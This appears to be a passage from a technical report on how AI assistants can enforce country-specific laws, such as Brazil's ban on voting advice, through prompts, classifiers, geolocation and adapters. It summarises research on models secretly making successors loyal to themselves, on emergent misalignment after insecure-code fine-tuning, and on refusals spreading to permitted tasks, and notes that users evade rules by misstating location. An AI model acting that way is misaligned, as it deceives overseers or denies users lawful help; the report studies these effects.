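The gap between the models was much smaller on two public sets of moderation data. On the first, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%, and GPT-5 with reasoning had 79.8%. On the second, both sizes scored between 79% and 80%, and GPT-5 scored 81.0%. F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

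In the *BabelSafe* tests, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy-reading classifiers the relevant rule with each item. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94% of simple violations and 72% of refined ones, far more than the general classifiers, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the simple requests that complied with the rule. BabelGuard-7B, the larger of the researchers' own classifiers, caught 99% of simple violations and 97% of refined ones, but wrongly flagged 19% of the refined requests that complied. It had an advantage because it was trained on examples made from the same rules.

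The figures for the assistant's replies, which matter more for Brazil because the ban applies to the service's answers, are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote replies close to the line between lawful and unlawful. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 44% of those that broke the rule, and BabelGuard-7B caught 49%. Both had false-positive rates that rounded to 0.00. A reply that subtly favours one candidate could well get past both. The Portuguese items come from a proposed Brazilian AI law, not from the election rules, so the test gives only a rough idea of how well these classifiers would enforce the ban.

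General models used as classifiers can also refuse to give a verdict. In *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases, which the paper left out of its accuracy score. A service would need to decide in advance whether a reply goes through when this happens. Developers can read the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard gives for each decision, which should help them find unclear clauses in a policy. However, OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received.

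Reading a policy also takes time. *LPG* (2026) found that classifiers that reason at length before deciding ran more than ten times slower than the alternatives. OpenAI reduces the computing needed by using small, fast classifiers to find content on a sensitive subject and sending only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. In some cases OpenAI lets the answer go out while the check is still running and steps in later if necessary. A voter may already have read the recommendation by the time the service removes it, though the delay may be acceptable for some other kinds of content.

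### Why a good classifier can make mostly wrong blocks

Few messages ask for voting advice, so even a small error rate on all the others produces many wrong blocks. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a day, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, seek a voting recommendation. A classifier that blocks 95% of these and 1% of the rest would block 4,750 messages correctly and 9,950 wrongly, and would miss 250.

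If $p$ is the share of messages that seek a recommendation, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $e$ the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)e} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.32$$

Only about a third of the blocks correctly detect a request for voting advice, and under a worldwide rule the law requires even fewer of them. If 6% of the messages come from Brazil and Brazilians ask for voting advice as often as everyone else, only 285 of the 4,750 correct detections are in the country where the law applies. The other 4,465 stop people from getting an answer that is lawful where they live.

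If the rule applies only in Brazil, the classifier checks 60,000 messages. It still blocks the 285 recommendation requests there, and wrong blocks fall from 9,950 to 597. About a third of blocks are still correct, because limiting the rule removes both kinds of message in equal proportion.

The proportion of correct blocks rises when more messages seek a recommendation. In the week before an election, perhaps 5% of Brazilian messages would do so. The same classifier would then make 2,850 correct blocks and 570 wrong ones, so about five in six blocks would be correct. Giving the legal rule an end date therefore also limits errors, because blocking stops when hardly anyone is asking for a recommendation.

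A second check also helps. Suppose a slower classifier, which works from the written policy, reviews only the 882 Brazilian messages that the first one flagged. It confirms 95% of the true cases and clears 90% of the false ones.

| Hypothetical set-up | Messages checked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, worldwide | 1,000,000 | 4,750 (285 in Brazil) | 9,950 |
| One classifier, Brazil only | 60,000 | 285 | 597 |
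| One classifier, Brazil only, week before an election | 60,000 | 2,850 | 570 |
| Two classifiers in sequence, Brazil only | 60,000, then 882 | About 271 | About 60 |

About four blocks in five would then be correct, but the system would miss 29 requests instead of 15. The estimate also assumes the two classifiers make mistakes independently, but a confusing message may mislead both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

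The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the system does with flagged messages. The service could add the Brazilian paragraph to the system prompt and let the main model answer, instead of blocking the message. A wrongly flagged question about a football club's election would then usually get a normal reply, because the rule doesn't cover club elections. But compliance would again depend on whether the main model follows its prompt, so a careful provider might also check the reply.

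### Regional blocks

A regional block removes that dependence on a model's judgement. When a session starts, the service assigns it a country, usually from the network address, the account or the phone's settings. Code compares the country with a list and switches the feature off if it matches. The record could be very short:

| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Feature | Conversations about candidates and parties |
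| Off in | Brazil |
| From and until | 2 March to 31 October 2026 |
| Exception | A link to the electoral court's voting information |
| Message shown | "This assistant can't discuss candidates in Brazil during the election period." |

The entry under "Feature" does not show the difficulty of blocking a topic. Code can easily switch off a whole product, a button or an image tool, and xAI has restricted image editing in Grok by territory. But code cannot recognise a conversation about candidates, so blocking a topic requires a classifier, which will make errors. To avoid classifiers altogether, the provider would have to withdraw the assistant from Brazil. In the hypothetical example, that would stop all 300 daily requests for a recommendation and 59,700 other messages.

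Companies sometimes block a whole topic. Prem and Kshirsagar note that in 2024 Google generally restricted what its assistant Gemini said about elections and sent users elsewhere. In 2026 it lets Gemini answer election questions, with results from the Associated Press and Google Search. In Brazil, blocking the whole topic would also remove the neutral information that the rule allows.

A user's apparent location may not match where they live or where they are. A Brazilian on holiday in Lisbon may appear to be in Portugal, and a visitor to Rio whose phone sends its traffic through its home network in France may appear to be in France. Company networks and virtual private networks can also place a user in the wrong country by sending their traffic through a server elsewhere, and an account may still show a country that its owner has left.

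Errors in locating users affect country-specific prompts and classifiers as well as regional blocks, because all three rely on the same location information. If a service located 97% of its Brazilian users correctly, a classifier that catches 95% of the prohibited requests it checks would catch about 92% of those made in Brazil. People can also deliberately misstate their location or reword a request. Using several layers makes this harder, because a check on the reply may catch a request that gets past the prompt.

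### What the user can see, and how the layers compare

A regional block is the easiest layer for users to notice, because a feature is missing or a notice has replaced it. A rule in the system prompt can be invisible. If the assistant describes the candidates neutrally, a voter cannot tell whether the law, the company's own standards or chance produced that answer. OpenAI has committed to marking what it leaves out because of local law, which would solve this if the fallback message named the law, as the illustrative one does.

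Asking an assistant which rules it follows is a poor substitute for reading them. Mittal (2026, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*) asked four models to state their safety rules in 45 categories of harm, then tested whether they followed them. Their behaviour matched the stated rules 25% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. The most consistent model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave no rule clear enough to test in 29% of the categories. The study covers rules that came from training, which have no text to compare the answers with. An auditor can read the exact wording of a rule in a prompt or a classifier policy, and see when it changed, if the company keeps a record and grants access.

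The speeds below apply when the layer already exists and the wording of the rule is settled. All of them are estimates except the one for the system prompt.

| Layer | Speed of change | Precision | What the user sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Can state the conduct and its exceptions in full, but depends on the model following them | Often nothing, unless the fallback message gives the reason | The model gives in to the user's request, or overlooks the rule in a long prompt |
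| Rule fetched when relevant | Minutes to hours | As for the system prompt, with less unrelated text | As for the system prompt | The search step misses an indirect question, or fetches the rule without its exception |
| Fixed-category classifier | Days, or longer if people must label new examples | High for cases like its training examples; exceptions need examples of their own | A block or a replaced answer | It misses local rules that its categories don't cover |
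| Policy-reading classifier | Minutes to edit, hours or days with testing | Good on a single clear rule, weaker when rules interact | A block or a replaced answer, sometimes after a delay | It misapplies exceptions and misses replies close to the line |
| Regional block | Hours to a day for an existing switch | None within the blocked feature | A missing feature or a notice | It stops lawful uses, and it follows a wrong location |

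## Working out which country's rules apply

System prompts, classifiers and regional blocks for a single country work only if the service locates the user correctly. If it mistakenly locates the São Paulo voter in Lisbon, she will get a recommendation no matter how well the rule against it is worded.

### Where the user is, and which country the question concerns

The content of an answer depends on the law of the country the question is about, but most restrictions on giving it come from the country the user is in. If a Canadian living in Germany asks an assistant how much notice her former employer in Toronto owed her, the answer has to come from the employment law that applies in Ontario. Any German limit on what an AI service may say about legal matters would normally still apply, because she is in Germany.

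Most users ask about the country they are in, so it is easy to build a service that stores only one country. If a Canadian in Germany asks about notice periods in Toronto, such a service might give her the German ones, or lift the German limits because her question mentions Toronto. Some rules depend on both the user's location and the country the question is about. The illustrative system prompt for Brazil's ban covers users in Brazil who ask about Brazilian elections, so someone in São Paulo could still ask whom to support in a Portuguese election.

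### The signals a service can use

Most services first check the network address, the number that identifies an internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, the company uses this address and other signals to infer a user's country or region, partly to show the features available there. Users can stop Claude from using their location in web searches, but they can't turn off this inference. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members' location?* states that the company does not collect precise locations, such as those from GPS or Wi-Fi.

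Commercial databases translate network addresses into places. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of them on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using connections whose real position they knew. Each database put fewer than 1% in the wrong country. The median error in position was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The databases assign one position to a whole block of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks contained connections more than 100 km apart. A network address is therefore a fairly good guide to which country someone is in, but a poor guide to which American state a mobile user is in.

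The 1% figure is probably too low for an assistant's real users, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place. They did this to exclude virtual private networks and addresses that many subscribers share, which are the connections a service is most likely to misplace. Errors also cluster. For example, two of the databases each put 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) gives a much higher figure, about 30% in the wrong country, but only among addresses whose recorded position the researchers had already corrected.

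In August 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi because of a state law on age checks. Some people outside the state then had trouble using the service because their phone companies routed traffic through servers in Mississippi, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Over Age Verification Law*.

The service can also use the account's country, which may be out of date, or what users say about themselves. Users' own statements are the best evidence of which country a question concerns, but users can lie about where they are, and someone who says "I'm Brazilian" may live in Boston.

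An operator that knows where its customers are can tell the provider. If it doesn't, the provider may guess. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread called *Models are told the user is in the USA* describes what happened when a developer turned on the web search tool without giving a location. Asked which country the user was in, GPT-5.5 answered the United States, because the service had added a line to its instructions giving that as the estimated location. A reply called this expected behaviour and advised developers to set the location themselves. The developer also found a setting that removes the line. Leaving the location blank would have been safer, since a model or piece of code that receives "United States" can't detect that nobody checked the location.

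Putting the user's location in the model's prompt has side effects even when the location is correct. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 open-ended requests unrelated to place, and set the user's country to each of 193 countries in turn. Without a location, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04% of answers. With the location in the system prompt, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. For example, when the user's country was Kiribati, one model asked for a metaphor about time wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

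The system prompt in that experiment also included "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references. But even replacing the country with "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to 2.2%, with phrases such as "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals". It therefore seems better to keep the location in the service's own code and mention a country to the model only when a local rule or question makes it relevant.

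### What models assume when the user names no country

Language is the one signal that every written request contains. Wang and Suresh tested how much it determines which country's rules a model applies. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Mandarin Chinese. None of the prompts named a country. They gave the prompts to four models from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

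Each prompt ran with no added system prompt, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best answer. The combinations produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator who could not see the models' names labelled each answer with the country whose rules it assumed, or as a comparison of several countries, or as general.

| Added system prompt | English prompts: answers that assumed US rules | Chinese prompts: answers that assumed Chinese rules |
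|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Single best answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

(The first two rows combine the paper's separate results for the American and Chinese models.)

Asking the models for a single answer tripled the share of English prompts they answered under US rules, even though the instruction gives no information about location. Without it, most answers to English prompts compared countries or stayed general. The instruction made little difference to the Chinese prompts. About half of the answers to those assumed Chinese rules in every condition.

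The language of the prompt affected which country's rules the models assumed more than the models' country of origin did. When the models had to give one answer, the Chinese ones assumed US rules for 81.1% of prompts in English, compared with 69.6% for the American ones. The American models assumed Chinese rules for 58.8% of prompts in Chinese. Changing the language shifted all seven models in the same direction.

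A second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3%. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes the difference, because the translated prompts also differ in wording and the companies that serve the models may add hidden local instructions. They suggest that English training text comes disproportionately from American sources, but they can't test this with their design. The prompts are bare phrases, whereas real users may add details in conversation. The audit covers only two languages, and it did not measure whether anyone noticed or acted on an answer for the wrong country.

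Models seem to make this error less often on real questions. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on English questions that people had put to chatbots. The answers defaulted to an American perspective in 9.1% of cases without web search and 13.1% with it, though search helped Gemini. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions in the hand-labelled set concern legal matters, and for many of the others the country makes no difference to the answer, so the rate on questions about law could be much higher than 9%.

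### The date

A service can determine the date more reliably than the location, because its servers have clocks. To judge the date, the model has only its training text, which ends earlier, so code should check the rule's dates. It should do this for every answer, using the territory's local time rather than the server's, because a conversation that begins the evening before a ban may continue after midnight.

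Fixed dates, such as the start of the EU's marking duty on 2 August 2026 or the days around a Brazilian vote, can go into a calendar in advance, but court orders can't. The digital-rights group EFF reported that a federal district court had blocked Mississippi's age-check law until the Supreme Court lifted the injunction in August 2025, although one justice thought the law was probably unconstitutional. A calendar or a model trained in July would have been wrong by September, so someone has to follow the case and change the entry.

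Providers can more easily overlook the end of a legal rule than its start. A provider that applies a new rule late may face a fine, but one that keeps applying a rule no longer in force only annoys users who may not know why the assistant refused them.

A question can be about a different date from the one on which the user asks it, just as it can be about a different place from the one the user is in. Someone completing last year's tax return needs last year's rates, even though today's law decides whether the assistant may give tax advice.

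### A threshold for uncertain locations

Often the service has only a probability that the user is in the territory. Call it $p$. Let $c_1$ be the cost of restricting someone whom the law does not cover, and $c_2$ the cost of a breach. Applying the restriction has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_1$, and not applying it has an expected cost of $p\,c_2$. The service should apply the restriction when

$$p\,c_2 > (1-p)\,c_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

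If a needless restriction costs 1 and a breach costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. Suppose a session has a network address in Portugal, and 2% of such sessions really come from Brazil. On that evidence the service should leave the answer alone. Then suppose the account is registered in Brazil, which is true of 95% of the people who are really in Brazil and 5% of those who are really in Portugal. The probability becomes

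$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28$$

The service should now apply Brazil's ban, even though the user is more likely to be in Portugal, because that lowers the expected loss from 2.5 to 0.72. About 72 of every 100 people it treats this way will be refused an answer that is lawful where they are.

The result depends heavily on the costs, which fall on different people. Lawmakers set much of $c_2$ through penalties. REVERA's *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content* gives the maximum fine under the EU's transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mississippi's law allows up to $10,000 per user. Most of $c_1$ falls on users and affects the provider only through lost business. If the provider counts a needless restriction as 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 1%, and almost anyone with a link to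 Brazil will get the restricted answer. Weak enforcement raises the threshold. A provider that expects a breach to cost it only 0.5 will not restrict anyone until the probability passes 67%.

Treating each answer as a separate gamble is also a simplification. A regulator is more likely to look at whether the provider took reasonable steps overall, and ten thousand breaches may cost far more, or far less, than ten thousand times one breach. The formula is still useful because, to use it, the provider must state how many needless restrictions it would accept to avoid one breach. The nine here is made up, and a provider that chose it could reasonably be asked why.

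### When the place is unknown or two laws apply

The service can ask the user. If the annoyance of a question counts as 0.3 and the answer is always true, then with the values above, asking is better than guessing whenever $p$ is between about 3% and 70%. The session with a Portuguese address and a Brazilian account falls in that range. But not everyone will answer truthfully. The Canadian asking about notice has good reason to say truthfully that her job was in Toronto, while a voter who wants a recommendation may have learned to get one by naming another country. Asking is therefore more reliable for finding the country a question concerns than for enforcing a restriction.

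Wang and Suresh recommend asking which country the user means when the answer depends on it and the user hasn't said. They also warn that repeated questions are a burden, especially for newcomers and international students who may not know a country's official terms. As an alternative, they suggest stating the assumed country at the start or briefly outlining how the rules differ between countries. With an opening such as "This describes US federal tax", Canadian taxpayers would have seen that the answer used the wrong country's rules. Such a statement doesn't make forbidden conduct legal, however. Brazil's ban would still cover a recommendation made in São Paulo, even if it opened with "for readers outside Brazil".

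Another option is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. This works if one country forbids or requires something that the others leave optional, and Anthropic has done it with the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, a secret key replaces the usual random number in choosing between them. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but someone with the key can detect. Anthropic applies the watermark globally because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", but it describes this as the arrangement at launch and says it will keep evaluating other approaches. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marks also cover text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic is adding them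 to models released before the duty began.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why the company couldn't watermark text for European users only, since the method needs no retraining. Someone replied that the provider can't know, when the model writes a text, where that text will end up. This fits REVERA's reading of the law, under which the EU rules cover any organisation whose outputs are used in the EU, wherever it is based. A user in Toronto may write a report that a client publishes in Paris. If the law depends on where the output is used, knowing the user's location would not be enough to tell which rules apply. Anthropic's statement gives only the practical reason.

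The threshold formula helps explain why a worldwide rule is acceptable here. Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind test in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, so for most people outside Europe $c_1$ is close to zero, and so is the threshold. Some people do object. CREATe, a copyright research centre, describes a developer who released a tool to remove the marks because he disliked how Claude applies them. CREATe also notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day, so one worldwide mark may satisfy both the European and Californian laws. For Brazil's ban $c_1$ is much higher, so applying it worldwide would burden people elsewhere far more.

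The last option is to withdraw the feature, either because two laws conflict or because compliance costs too much. Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi, saying its small team couldn't spare the resources to build the age checks and parental consent that the state required. Withdrawal can be temporary. Mississippi Free Press reported in *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults* that the service later reopened to adults in the state.

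## The argument for keeping these rules out of the deep training

Once a service knows which country's rule applies, it still needs somewhere to keep that rule. A developer could train it into the model during pretraining or the main post-training, which together make up the deep training. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. The right behaviour differs from place to place, and it changes on dates that legislatures, regulators and courts choose.
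2. One set of weights serves every place, and it stays fixed between releases.
3. A rule that a developer trains in early is costly to install, affects behaviour it was not meant to affect, and is hard to remove.
4. Someone must be able to show which rule applied at a given moment and who changed it.
5. A layer outside the deep training can carry the rule well enough.

Developers should therefore keep law-dependent rules in the policy layer, or in late fine-tuning that they can remove. They should use deep training for dispositions that ought to hold everywhere, including the disposition to follow the policy layer's rules.

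The argument compares two places to keep a rule, and neither has to be perfect. But it depends on having a prompt, classifier or other layer outside the trained model that can implement the rule. Without one, the provider would have to train the rule into the model, however slow that was, or withdraw the feature.

### Laws differ by place and change on other people's dates

AI companies did not choose when Brazil's ban on recommending candidates, Mississippi's age checks and the EU's marking duty began. Published dates can also change, as the EU's provisional delay for older systems showed.

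A provider can avoid the variation by adopting one rule everywhere, but that works only when the rule places almost no burden on people in places that don't require it. This is true of Anthropic's watermark but not of a ban on voting advice.

Differences in local law also affect only a small part of what an assistant does. A change in a national election law gives OpenAI no reason to loosen its root rules, such as those against helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Under this argument, most safety training can therefore stay in the deep training.

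### One set of weights serves every place

If a developer trained a model never to rank candidates, it would refuse to rank them in Portugal and Canada as well as in Brazil. The developer could instead train a conditional rule, such as "in Brazil, do not rank candidates." Models can learn this kind of behaviour. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, which it trains its models to follow. The model is meant to behave differently with teenagers than with adults, using the same weights.

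A conditional rule still needs the service to supply the country and the date. Otherwise the model has to guess the country, largely from the language of the question, as Wang and Suresh found. Even when a model knows the country, it can apply another country's rule. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning across jurisdictions, bases its wrong answers on errors its designers consider recurrent, including confusing jurisdictions and swapping their rules. If the service has to send "Brazil, 3 October 2026" with every conversation, it could send the rule as well.

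A conditional rule also can't cover a law that nobody has passed yet. A developer can train a model not to rank candidates in Brazil until 31 October, but that training can't account for a court ruling issued next year.

The other reply is that developers now replace models so often that the weights hardly stay fixed. OpenAI's release notes largely support this. OpenAI added GPT-5 to ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed it on 13 February 2026, about six months later. GPT-4.1 was available there for nine months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026 and the next flagship reasoning model in the notes, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, 126 days later. It also updated the smaller Instant models between those launches.

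Brazil's court approved its rules 216 days before the first round of voting. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant two weeks after the approval and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, and it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A company that wanted to train the ban into its models had several chances before the vote. It would have had about two years to do the same with the EU's marking duty, which lawmakers adopted in 2024.

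Changing a model's weights is fast enough for some laws but too slow for those that take effect at once, as when the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law in August 2025. Retraining is also badly suited to rules that end on a fixed day, because the developer would need a new release ready for that date, such as 1 November.

Frequent releases also don't replace every copy of the old weights. When OpenAI announced on 28 May 2026 that it would retire the o3 model, it kept o3 in ChatGPT for another 90 days and left the API, through which operators use its models, unchanged. A Brazilian newspaper whose chatbot ran on an older model would not get a rule that OpenAI had trained into a newer one.

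Tying a legal rule to a release also makes the rule depend on everything else in that release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected more content that broke or might break the company's rules. If that version had also included a new legal rule, withdrawing it would have removed the rule too.

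### What early training does, and how long it lasts

The best evidence on early training comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the text about AI that a model reads in pretraining affects how it later behaves as an AI assistant. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

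The first version was trained on ordinary web text and some higher-quality material. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of the second version's training text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations in one version's training text and well in the other's.

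The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. On these, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model trained with documents about bad AIs 51%, and the model trained with documents about good AIs 9%. On the rest, which the documents did not cover, the documents about good AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

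These differences remained after post-training, which was the same for all four models and used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model trained with good documents chose it 9% of the time.

A disposition that lasts like this is useful if it is honesty, but a nuisance if it is a refusal to discuss candidates, which should end after a runoff. Installing it also takes a lot of computing. Each of the four training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The pretraining that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 comes to as much as 1.15 million processor-hours (47 days × 24 hours × 1,024 processors).

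However, two of Tice and colleagues' own results weaken the premise. In one, they added the good documents only at the very end of base training, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens. After post-training, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such documents throughout, and it used about a tenth as much artificial text. If computing time rises in line with the amount of text, the extra stage would take roughly 36 processor-hours, although the developer would have to repeat the post-training.

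The other concerns permanence, since later training can reverse some early effects. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to correct.

The study has other limits. The models are small by current standards, the test has only two options per question, and the team could afford just one run of each version. It tested broad dispositions rather than legal rules. It shows that early training can have lasting effects, but not that a narrow rule about Brazil would last as long.

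### How narrow training spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues report the best-known case of training that changed behaviour far beyond its target in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. On a chosen set of open-ended questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

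Later researchers found the effect with bad medical advice and many other kinds of data, but their tests varied so much that the results were hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) used the same procedure to train eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 13 narrow datasets. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give bad medical advice.

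Their measure compares how often a behaviour occurs before and after fine-tuning. If $r$ is the rate before and $r'$ the rate after, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. Llama-3.3-70B had an average shift of 0.306, which would raise the rate of a behaviour from 10% of its answers to about 38%.

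The average shift varied widely across the eight models. It was largest in Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, though that model also lost some general ability, which could account for part of the shift. It was 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models were the least affected, but the researchers warn that the Qwen result may be due to its unusual design, which let their fine-tuning method reach only part of the network. A developer therefore can't assume either that a narrow change will stay narrow in its own model or that it will spread.

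The spread is also difficult to test for. Training on insecure code produced a misalignment score of 0.00, averaged over the eight models, on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues originally used. On the larger test, the same training raised discrimination by 0.18, which a developer who used only the short test would have missed.

The best objection to applying this work to legal rules comes from the same experiments. For 12 of the 13 sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these versions showed almost no shift. Betley and colleagues had a similar result when they changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad, but the model did not become broadly harmful. This suggests that the trouble comes from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions,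 and politely declining to choose a candidate implies nothing sinister. Neither team tested legal rules, and their results are poor grounds for expecting training on such a rule to make a model malicious.

If a legal rule spreads beyond its intended scope, the more likely result is needless refusal. A model trained to refuse one request may start refusing similar ones, so that a voter in Canada can't get a comparison of tax plans. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this on a very small scale. The researchers pretrained models on two simple copying tasks, then fine-tuned them to refuse one and keep doing the other. Refusals spread much more to the permitted task in models pretrained with a balanced curriculum (the plan for presenting training material) than in those pretrained with an imbalanced one. How far a rule added later spreads may therefore depend on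 choices the developer made long before the law existed. The evidence is thin, because copying tasks are very different from election questions.

There is also no dependable way yet to adjust the fine-tuning itself so that it stays narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere.

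### Taking a trained rule out again

The simplest way to undo training is to restore a copy of the weights saved before it, but this also discards everything the model has learned since. If a developer trained in an election rule in March and then spent six months improving the model, restoring the earlier copy in November would lose all of that work.

The alternative is unlearning, further training that tries to remove one thing and leave the rest. Researchers have mainly tested it on facts. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) tested ways to remove a secret that a model had learned. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model in reverse on the unwanted material. It made the secret harder to extract but also destroyed the refusals that safety training had installed. A gentler method damaged the refusals less, and a third barely changed them but left the secret easy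 to detect.

Another way to make a model forget something is to train it on false replacements. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that this also teaches the model to make things up about unrelated subjects, while methods that only suppressed the material generally did not increase this. So the damage depends on the method, and a developer that chose well might remove a rule cleanly. But it would have to check for several kinds of damage, since gradient ascent barely changed how often models made things up in one study but badly damaged refusals in the other.

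### Late fine-tuning and adapters

Premise 3 is much weaker against training that comes last. Late fine-tuning can take a few hours, and the developer can keep the original weights beside the new ones. An adapter makes this easier still. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a table of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

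Suppose $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many. To remove the rule, the developer stops adding $BA$, which restores the old model exactly. Many of the fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues tested were adapters, so an adapter can still spread bad behaviour while it is attached, but the developer doesn't have to train that behaviour out afterwards.

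If each of eight rules can be on or off, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a provider using a separate adapter for each would have to train and store them all. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) proposes training one extra network that produces the adapter for a given combination on demand.

Their system starts with eight written safety policies, on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. A separate model turns each policy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network combines the lists, and the operator can hide any policy from it. A generator network then uses the combined list to produce the numbers in $A$ and $B$. The system adds these to the main model, whose own weights never change.

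To teach the generator what each policy does, the researchers collected four responses to each harmful request. The main model wrote one when given only the relevant policy, one with no policy, one with all the policies, and one with all except the relevant one. The generator then learned to make adapters that reproduced the right kind of response for whichever policies were switched on.

The tests of the method used two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The safety rate is the share of answers that another model judged safe when all the policies were switched on.

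| Method | Versions needed for every combination of eight policies | Safety rate, smaller model | Safety rate, larger model | Average tokens per request, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1, with no choice of policies | 70.8% | 80.0% | Not given |
| Policies written in the prompt | 1 | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
| Separately trained models | 256 | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 1, plus the generator | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

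The generated adapters did as well as separate training and needed just over a quarter of the prompt's tokens. That reduction would matter to a provider with millions of users.

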